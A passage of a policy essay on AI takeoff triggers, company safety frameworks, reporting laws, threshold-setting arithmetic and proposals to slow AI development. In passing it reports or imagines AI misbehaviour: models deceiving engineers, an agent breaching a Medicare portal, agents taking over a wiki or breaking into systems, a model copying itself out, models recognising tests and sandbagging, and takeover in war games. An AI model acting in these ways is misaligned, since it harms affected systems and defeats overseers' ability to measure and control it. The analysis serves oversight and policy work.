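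The method also changed the group's own plans. When its members wrote a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause, they realised that the countries would need verification technology that did not yet exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

The same test can be applied to the agreed measures. Suppose that in March 2028 the FRONTIER Act is law, CAISI has its 184 staff and the Illinois audits have begun. The American company notices its model deceiving the engineers and reports this within 72 hours, the limit in the bill. At fifty times the old pace, its research advances by about five months in those 72 hours. If CAISI then took 11 weeks to investigate, as METR did at Anthropic, the company would make more than ten years of progress at the old pace before the investigation ended.

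Experts who work faster would not solve the problem. The company would still fear its rival, the rival would still want to catch up, and a disclosure law would change neither incentive. Secure hospitals and power grids would limit what an escaped model could do, but the research would continue.

The measures help more if the story starts earlier. When progress is twice as fast as it used to be, roughly the pace METR measured at Anthropic this autumn, 72 hours bring only six days' worth of progress at the old pace, and an 11-week investigation brings about five months' worth. Officials would have time to understand the warning, and engineers might finish the verification technology. The two governments could then agree on limits and check that both were keeping them.

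A story like this proves little by itself. The AI Futures Project warns that people overrate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail, and says a policy should also work in many other plausible worlds. For a modest measure, it suggests finding a story in which the measure matters and asking how contrived the plot had to be. This story requires an early warning, a government that believes it and a rival willing to negotiate.

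It also requires deciding in advance what to do. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to write guidelines for a sudden jump in capability, including how much human oversight automated research needs and how companies could move staff and computing power to defence. These would be of little use if AI stayed normal, so CFG's requirement that an option be valuable in several futures might exclude them. But they would cost very little to write, and they are among the few items on either list designed for a fast takeoff.

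## Writing rules that tighten when warning signs appear

Guidelines for a sudden jump in AI capability are useful only if people can recognise the jump and have already agreed how to respond. A trigger defines in advance what counts as a jump and what response follows.

People who disagree about the odds of a fast takeoff can compromise on triggers. Someone who puts the odds at 5 per cent gives up little by accepting a restriction that would apply only after events they don't expect, while someone who puts them at 40 per cent gets a restriction that legislators would probably reject today. The Institute for Progress favours concrete thresholds partly because some of the disagreement about slowing AI research comes from different predictions about how far automation can go. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they have also joined efforts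 to find indicators that could help decide between their view and that of *AI 2027*.

The bargain depends on what sets off the trigger. If ordinary progress would set it off, people who expect AI to be normal have in effect agreed to early restriction. But if nothing could set it off in time, people who fear a fast takeoff have agreed to a resilience-only policy.

### Choices in designing a trigger

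The table sets out the choices for one imaginary trigger, aimed at AI systems that can do AI research without human help.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Marks from expert reviewers for open-ended research by AI agents, mixed with human work so that reviewers can't tell which is which |
| Threshold | Reviewers would accept a quarter of the agents' papers |
| Measurer | Two evaluators whom a public agency appoints, with access to unreleased models |
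| Response | The company stops using the model to develop its successor until evaluators have checked its safeguards |
| Authority | A named official gives the order, and a court can review it within days |
| Expiry | The order lapses after 90 days unless new evidence supports renewal |

Indicators are hard to choose because the easiest things to measure are often not the dangerous ones. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought academic benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk and preferred operational thresholds, such as the ability to automate research or to work independently for long periods.

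Even full automation of AI research would not prove that a fast takeoff had begun. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's assessment of Anthropic persuaded him that automation is much closer than he had thought. It only moderately raised his expectation of an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could later limit how much extra labour adds to the total research effort.

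A trigger based on automation could therefore go off in a world where AI does all the research and progress continues at its present pace. An indicator of acceleration would track the danger more closely, but it would give less warning, and the measurements are imprecise. According to Mowshowitz, METR's overall range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic is about 1.3 to 3 times, so nobody could say whether the company had crossed a threshold of double the earlier rate. One solution is to let automation trigger light measures, such as closer inspection, and to require signs of acceleration before imposing more burdensome ones.

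Who should do the measuring is just as contentious. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

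METR has still published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so the social ties haven't made it useless. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, whereas Anthropic could withdraw access it had granted voluntarily. Voluntary access is good enough for research, but when a measurement can trigger restrictions on a company, the measurer must be someone the company can't dismiss.

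Legal authority also has to fit the threshold. The Next Web reported in October that under a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of the company's critics called this an enormously high bar. That standard would defeat the purpose of an early threshold, because officials would have to wait until catastrophe was imminent. A court could instead decide whether the evaluators had found the condition that the law describes, which is a narrower question that judges could answer faster.

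An expiry date limits the damage from a false alarm, because it is easier to make officials justify renewing a rule than to make them admit a mistake. The planners of the 1976 swine flu vaccination had not decided in advance what evidence would make them switch to stockpiling the vaccine.

### From if-then commitments to company frameworks

AI developers began to adopt triggers voluntarily in 2023. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, proposed that companies state in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

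Holden Karnofsky described the general pattern in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his leading example, if a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that customers cannot easily get that help.

The largest developers' frameworks still follow this pattern. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches a higher level needs stronger protection against theft or misuse. Mengesha also describes firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but Anthropic has since loosened its commitment.

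Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted this year, relies more on regular risk reports and a safety roadmap. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. That reply has some merit, because nobody writing thresholds in 2023 could know which tests would still be informative in 2026. But if a company may rewrite a condition after meeting it, the condition is only a statement of intent, and competitors and governments can't plan around it as they could around a commitment.

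Companies sometimes slow down without a written rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that, after this year's incidents, they slowed some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive scores. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks they should keep slowing down where necessary, but that lasting safety will probably require shared technical standards enforced across the industry.

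### What the laws require at a threshold

California, New York and the European Union have all drawn on the companies' frameworks. Their rules mostly require companies to write things down and report them.

| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Duty to report | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Each large developer | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they put lives in imminent danger | Whatever the developer's own framework prescribes |
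| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Each large developer | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Whatever the developer's own framework prescribes |
| EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025 | Each company that signs | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic capabilities and what they do about them. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the law makes a voluntary if-then commitment enforceable. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

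This arrangement rewards companies that promise less, since they have fewer promises to break and the statute sets no minimum response. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends this as another case where the company needs flexibility.

New York came closer to an automatic restriction. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The act still has a much shorter reporting deadline than California's and sets up an office to oversee developers.

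The EU Code of Practice goes furthest. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define tiers of risk, estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached, and stop if they can't judge the risks acceptable. This commitment covers development as well as release, so it applies even to models that a company doesn't release. However, the code is voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable. Separately, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect in August 2026, but the Commission decides case by case whether to use them, so warning signs don't trigger them automatically.

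None of the three rules sets a public threshold that restricts a model without a further decision by the company or an official. Reporting duties are still worth having, because a trigger can't work without information.

### The Montreal Protocol's scheduled reassessments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty that tightened as evidence arrived. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required developed countries only to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 but were still establishing its cause when countries signed.

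The treaty requires its members to reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of substitutes. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, they can do this by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member about six months later without ratification. Adding a new chemical, however, takes an amendment that countries have to ratify.

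The procedure worked quickly. In 1990 members agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Governments that doubted the danger in 1987 had been able to accept a modest cut, and those that feared it were guaranteed that the question would come up again.

Independent measurement also helped. In 2018, US government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The scientists could take the measurements without anyone's permission because CFCs mix into the air around the world.

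AI evaluators have no such freedom, since the most important evidence is inside a few companies. The ozone layer also changed slowly enough for a four-year cycle and a five-year delay in detecting cheating. An AI capability that doubles every seven months grows more than a hundredfold in four years. AI policymakers could copy the Protocol's expert panels, fixed dates and simple procedure for tightening existing limits, but they would need reviews every few months and triggers that take effect between reviews without a meeting.

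### Setting the threshold early enough

A threshold has to lie below the dangerous level, because the capability keeps growing while people measure it and respond. Suppose it doubles every d months. Evaluators learn that a model has reached a given level m months afterwards, and the response takes another r months to work. During those months the capability grows by a factor of 2^((m+r)/d). For the response to arrive just in time, the threshold must therefore be

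threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−(m+r)/d).

If measurement takes three months and the response takes six, the total lag is nine months. With a doubling time of seven months, the threshold should be about 41 per cent of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of three months, the capability doubles three times during the lag, so the threshold should be one eighth of the dangerous level. The table adds other lags and METR's recent estimate that the time horizon doubles every 129 days.

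| Measurement lag and response lag | Threshold if capability doubles every 7 months | Every 129 days | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months and 18 months | 13% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 3 months and 6 months | 41% | 23% | 13% |
| 3 months and 1 month | 67% | 52% | 40% |

The row with an 18-month response describes a government that starts writing a law only after it detects the danger. If the capability doubled every 129 days, that government would have to act at 3 per cent of the dangerous level, which few people would regard as a warning sign. If the law had already passed and officials needed only a month to apply it, the threshold could rise to 52 per cent. Preparation therefore benefits both people who dislike restrictions and people who want them, because it lets a government wait for much better evidence.

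A fast takeoff could also shorten the doubling time after the alarm. Suppose a government sets the threshold at 41 per cent of the dangerous level because the capability has been doubling every seven months. If the doubling time halves as soon as a model crosses the threshold, the capability reaches the dangerous level in four and a half months, halfway through the nine-month lag. Designers should set the threshold using the fastest growth they consider plausible during the lag, even if they have never observed growth that fast.

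Errors in the measured level use up the margin in the same way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a test understated a model's ability by that factor, a reading of 41 per cent of the dangerous level would mean 94 per cent, and less than three weeks would remain. A cautious designer would lower the threshold to about 18 per cent. The correction is unnecessary if the same test defines the dangerous level, since the error then affects the reading and the dangerous level by the same factor.

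The formula can't be used to set the dangerous level itself, and hours of software work are a poor guide to it. Experts can more easily agree on a concrete event, such as a model completing a whole research project, and work backwards to the easier tasks that models would probably manage some months earlier.

### How much one alarm should change

A low threshold gives more time, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose a policymaker puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 10 per cent. A warning test detects 80 per cent of real takeoffs in time, and it also goes off in 10 per cent of normal worlds. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a fast takeoff becomes

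(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 47 per cent.

With the illustrative losses used earlier to compare decision rules, restriction is better than preparation only when the probability is above about 53 per cent. One alarm from a fairly good test leaves the probability just below that threshold. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also goes off, the probability rises to about 88 per cent, well above the threshold.

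People can accept this rule without sharing the 10 per cent starting point. With these tests and losses, one alarm justifies restriction for anyone who started above about 13 per cent, and two alarms for anyone who started above about 2 per cent. Two alarms are therefore enough for everyone in the 5 to 40 per cent range, so a two-alarm trigger is much easier to agree on than a restriction today.

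The second alarm adds this much evidence only if its errors are independent of the first alarm's. Two evaluators who analyse the same company data with similar methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second test has an 80 per cent chance of repeating a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of confirming a correct one. The second alarm then raises the probability only from 47 to 50 per cent, which still doesn't justify restriction. A government would learn more from combining different kinds of evidence, such as blind reviews of AI-written research and records of how companies use their computing power.

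Waiting for two alarms also means missing more real takeoffs. Two independent tests would both go off in only 64 per cent of real takeoffs. At least one would go off in 96 per cent of them, but also in 19 per cent of normal worlds. A trigger could therefore have two steps. One alarm could bring more frequent testing, tighter security and emergency funding for defences, which do little harm if the alarm is false, and a second could bring restrictions.

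Frequent testing makes false alarms more common. If evaluators ran one such test every quarter, with independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years would be 57 per cent. If they ran two, the chance that both would give a false alarm in the same quarter at some point in those two years would be about 8 per cent. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed warnings let harm build up unseen. It helps to publish the expected number of false alarms in advance, so that nobody can present the first one as proof that the system has failed.

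### How triggers have failed

These calculations assume that someone knows how accurate the tests are, but evaluators often don't. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

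Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Their doubt about detection is serious for any trigger. When a test gives no warning, a 10 per cent estimate of a fast takeoff falls to about 2 per cent if the test detects 80 per cent of takeoffs, but only to 9 per cent if it detects 20 per cent. A government that mistook the weaker test for the stronger one would therefore put the risk at about 2 per cent when its estimate should still be 9 per cent.

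The evidence about automated research has been weak too. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that this risk was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had used a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as negative. By August the company's best task-based tests of research ability could no longer measure progress because models already scored near the maximum, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report. Even with private data, METR couldn't be sure whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

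Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. Companies may resist by redacting evidence, as Anthropic did. It told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate worry if a fast takeoff is the danger. A public agency could see the full evidence and publish a summary, but outsiders would then have to trust the agency.

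Good measurements are useless if they arrive late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). A capability that doubles every 129 days grows by more than 60 per cent in three months. OpenAI also seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before it told the public (Moody, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, 2026).

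A developer may not know about an incident either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests because of a faulty connection to the internet. One happened in January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed that group of records. A later scan of about 481 million found nothing else as serious.

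A 72-hour reporting deadline does not shorten the seven months before anyone noticed. Regular searches by someone outside the company would shorten that delay, and the January case suggests that even preparing for an outside review can help. Deadlines work better against the delay in the Medicare case, particularly if the company has to tell both its own regulator and the government whose systems its agent entered.

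Competition can weaken a threshold after everyone has agreed on it. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals let a developer lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes the same capability threshold without them. The clause reflects the pressure companies face, but if every company adopted it, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its last two risk reports. A new threshold may well be better than the old one, but outsiders could judge more easily if companies reported results against both for a year and needed outside approval to loosen a threshold.

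People may also agree that something alarming has happened without having agreed on how to respond. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself. Existing frameworks have no clear rule for this case, and the cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies that would have to act haven't seen one another's plans. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, all the players wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but when they didn't know exactly where the danger point lay, each doubted that the others would contribute, and they stopped contributing enough.

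Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would file their if-then plans for a common set of scenarios. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, and a company could lose a financial bond if it failed to act as promised. Nobody has tried this for AI. Companies would have reasons to file vague plans. Detailed plans might help an attacker, so some filings would have to stay secret. Even so, an exercise could reveal, at little expense, that two agencies were each waiting for the other to act.

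### Objections from both camps

Narayanan and Kapoor can object that capability is the wrong thing to watch, and that the government should act when people deploy AI. In their guide, they describe plans to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for AI agents that cross thresholds for transformative effects. But they regard such thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for real-world impact. The government could restrict a model that passed every research test but changed little for years.

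Part of the answer is to match the response to the evidence. A capability alarm could trigger funding for hospitals and power grids and rules requiring faster security updates, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor support anyway. Restrictions could wait for a sign that the capability has effects outside the test, such as a measured acceleration in research or an incident that defenders couldn't contain. But waiting for such signs adds to the measurement lag. If they took another 12 months to appear, the total lag in the earlier example would rise from 9 to 21 months, and the threshold would have to fall from 41 to 13 per cent of the dangerous level.

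Triggers could also loosen rules, which would answer the fear that emergency powers only grow. A law might relax its testing requirements if, by a fixed date, AI agents' open-ended research still failed blind review and measured progress hadn't accelerated. Someone who believes the normal technology thesis should expect those conditions to be met, and someone who fears a fast takeoff would at least have chosen them.

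People who expect a fast takeoff object that the warning signs may never appear. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. People who raise this objection therefore see a trigger as an excuse to wait, and want the restrictions in place before any warning signs appear.

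Early thresholds and different kinds of evidence reduce this danger. A model can deliberately fail a test more easily than it can hide how much work it already does inside a company. But neither remedy would help if models went from the threshold to the dangerous level in less time than the response takes. A policymaker who thinks such a jump is likely has good reason to prefer early restriction.

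The two camps will disagree most about inconclusive results, which have been common so far. If an inconclusive test counts as an alarm, poor measurement could restrict AI indefinitely, even in a normal world. If it doesn't, a company gains by keeping its tests weak and its evidence private. An inconclusive result could instead give evaluators access to the unpublished data and a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to reach a conclusion. The company could not give the model more autonomy in the meantime, so a company with a harmless model would have a reason to make its tests clear.

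## Judging a deliberate slowdown as a hedge

A deliberate slowdown of AI development is the most expensive response that a trigger could set off. People in the industry now often call this pacing, meaning limits on the speed of the riskiest work, especially automated AI research. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed plan for a slowdown lasting about ten years. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help make a slowdown possible. The employees' request would cost far less than the ten-year plan if AI turned out to be a normal technology, though the two proposals sound alike.

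### What AI 2040 proposes

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story like *AI 2027*, but the group recommends this one as the least bad plan it knows of. In the story, American and Chinese leaders agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen spoke in Axios' *First look* (2026) of spreading the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

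In his July interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gave four principles for the plan, which the group calls Plan A:

1. Buy time. Governments ban rapid intelligence explosions, so AI keeps improving but not at a runaway pace.
2. Publish the research. Companies reveal how they train their models and what runs in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private.
3. Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries reach about the same level.
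4. Keep progress reversible. If the agreement collapses, each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since it began.

Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the plan would be enforced in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Big data centres are hard to hide and chip makers keep customer records, so the group thinks inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities.

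Development would stop completely for about six months in 2029 while engineers set up the monitoring. It would stop again later in the 2030s, once AI matched the best human experts. Those AI systems would then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, and if they failed, the second pause could continue indefinitely.

Kokotajlo asks for much less now. He wants the US government to fund monitoring devices, hire AI experts, protect whistleblowers, track chips, and either enforce its export controls or repeal them. These measures mostly prepare for a slowdown. He would also begin one by making the leading companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks research and training take perhaps half today, and he guesses that the limit would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

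He has also changed his mind about the order of events. *AI 2040* starts with the agreement, but he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He expects China to catch up only a little in the meantime, because its companies copy so much from American ones.

### Who would hold power under the plan

Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Published methods would help newer companies catch up, and outsiders could check what values a company was training into its models. As AI took over most paid work, governments would share the income through a citizens' dividend.

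However, the group does not want companies to publish model weights, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code. Plan A would therefore restrict the open releases that Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage.

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, thinks Plan A gives governments too much power. He argues that states have been responsible for more of history's horrors than businesses have, and that the proposed inspections would catch countries that broke the agreement but not officials who abused it. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that an American president can already commandeer companies and block models, and that publishing the research would expose abuse. In the discussion below the reply, a member of the group conceded that Plan A would involve governments in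 AI more than they are now, and called this a genuine downside for anyone who expects governments to handle that role badly.

The June order against Fable 5 supports the group's point about existing powers. But a permanent inspection system would make such powers easier to use and harder to give up.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also points out that Plan A explains in detail how each country would see the other's computing but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. Kokotajlo expects the governments to argue case by case, with "a lot of yelling", until a more formal process develops. That may be realistic, but a dispute over one training run could then end the whole agreement.

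### The employees' letter and conditional pacing

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask anyone to stop or pause.

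OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter's only request is for the ability to slow down, so it attracted signatories who disagree about what should happen next. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thinks companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive.

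Companies have a commercial reason to want that ability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. A company loses ground if it slows down alone, but not if its rivals slow down too. The endorsements are therefore better evidence that companies would accept a shared limit than that any of them would slow down alone.

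Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much stronger action, considers the letter too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in this way. The comparison is fair as a judgement of the danger, but no authority can yet slow AI development in every country the way a single authority can close a bridge. The signatories want governments to work on that problem.

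The Institute for Progress finds "pacing" too vague and proposes a conditional version. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to safer uses, such as serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

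AI might still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today. The arrangement would also waste less than a halt, because the company's engineers and chips would keep working. The Institute for Progress adds that, without a plan, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. A prepared slowdown could therefore save money even in a normal world, if the alternative was a slowdown imposed in a panic.

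### What a slowdown would cost if AI is normal

Alexander writes that if AI is on course for only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that a slowdown would matter because it could delay those innovations. One pointed out that if people had slowed AI development ten years ago, biomedical researchers would not have AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Those readers are right, and this delay would probably be the biggest drawback of a slowdown in a normal world.

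The downside of a slowdown depends on the type of limit. A ceiling at the level of the best human experts has little downside if AI never gets near it. A limit on research computing slows progress from the first day, however AI develops. A complete halt also has a large downside, particularly if nobody has built the monitoring equipment. Kokotajlo says inspectors could start today by checking that chips were cold and switched off, but it might then take 6 to 18 months to get new, monitored data centres working.

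If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, a slowdown might also do less harm than its critics fear, because slower invention would matter little while organisations were still learning to use existing models. Compatibly with this, Kokotajlo claims that AI frozen at today's level would still, over 20 years, change society about as much as the internet did. The harm would grow as organisations caught up, and some benefits, such as new medicines, may need better models.

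As a rough calculation, suppose normal AI would add half a percentage point a year to American growth, and a ten-year slowdown removed a fifth of that. Output would be 0.1 per cent lower after one year and about 1 per cent lower after ten. Losses over the decade would total about 5.5 per cent of a year's GDP, or roughly $1.7 trillion.

Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Officials would need powers to search for hidden data centres, and one reader imagined American immigration agents raiding suspected sites and often getting the wrong place. A country that cheated could use everyone else's published research while hiding its own. The AI Futures Project accepts that publication would weaken companies' commercial reasons to invent better algorithms. It sees this as an advantage, because nobody can take back an algorithm once people know it, but in a normal world the weaker incentive would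 only mean less innovation.

The restrictions could also outlast their purpose. Plan A's second pause ends when researchers are confident that they can build superintelligence safely. If AI never comes close to superintelligence, researchers may have nothing to test, and governments could keep the restrictions for decades while waiting for proof of safety. An agreement would therefore need an expiry date, as a trigger does.

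### How a slowdown could fail in a fast takeoff

The inspectors would miss about 1.5 per cent of the chips, or about a 67th of the total computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using all the missed chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after about six years the secret project could do what all the chips together can do now. If each halving took three years, it would need about 18 years.

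Publishing research could shorten that time. A contributor to the discussion *Plan A involves significant attempts to slow down algorithmic progress* argues that most technological progress over the last 200 years came from people freely sharing what they had learned, which implies that governments wanting to slow AI down should keep ideas inside the companies. The AI Futures Project expects weaker commercial incentives to slow the invention of new algorithms, but secret projects would still receive every new one. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger, so publishing, the most original part of the plan, might help the people it is meant to restrain.

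Kokotajlo argues convincingly that secret projects don't make an agreement pointless. If a project with few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in months, so having no agreement would be even more dangerous. But this also means that a slowdown is least reliable in the fastest takeoffs, when it is most needed.

The agreement might also collapse. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the race resumed in 2033, countries would have many more chips, so they might reach superintelligence in a month instead of the year it would have taken in 2029. Kokotajlo therefore wants the new data centres to be easy to destroy. Chips could stop working without a regular code from the rival country, or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. He hopes this would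 make destruction bloodless but admits it could still lead to a world war.

The group also simulated the future in war games. In roughly two of them, officials restricted computing power without knowing what companies used it for, and too few researchers could work with the models for alignment to make much progress. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

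Kokotajlo thinks humans would probably lose control of AI if the race continued, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent without the plan, the plan would cut the risk by 70 per cent. These are guesses by someone who helped to design the plan, but even he expects a substantial risk to remain. He and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt anything like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent.

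### Where the United States and China stand

In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

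The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

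None of these commitments would slow AI research, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes an early agreement along the lines of Plan A unlikely. The talks could still make a later agreement easier. The Institute for Progress wants American officials to use the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to check that both sides comply.

### Buying the option and using it

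A government can pay for the option to slow AI down without using it. The option includes monitoring equipment, trained inspectors, draft agreements and contacts in the other country. Society loses the benefits of faster progress only if the government uses the option.

Suppose a slowdown loses 100 units in a normal world and gains 150 in a fast takeoff, and the equipment for it costs 2 units in either world. A government that slows down now gains on average

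p × 150 − (1 − p) × 100 − 2,

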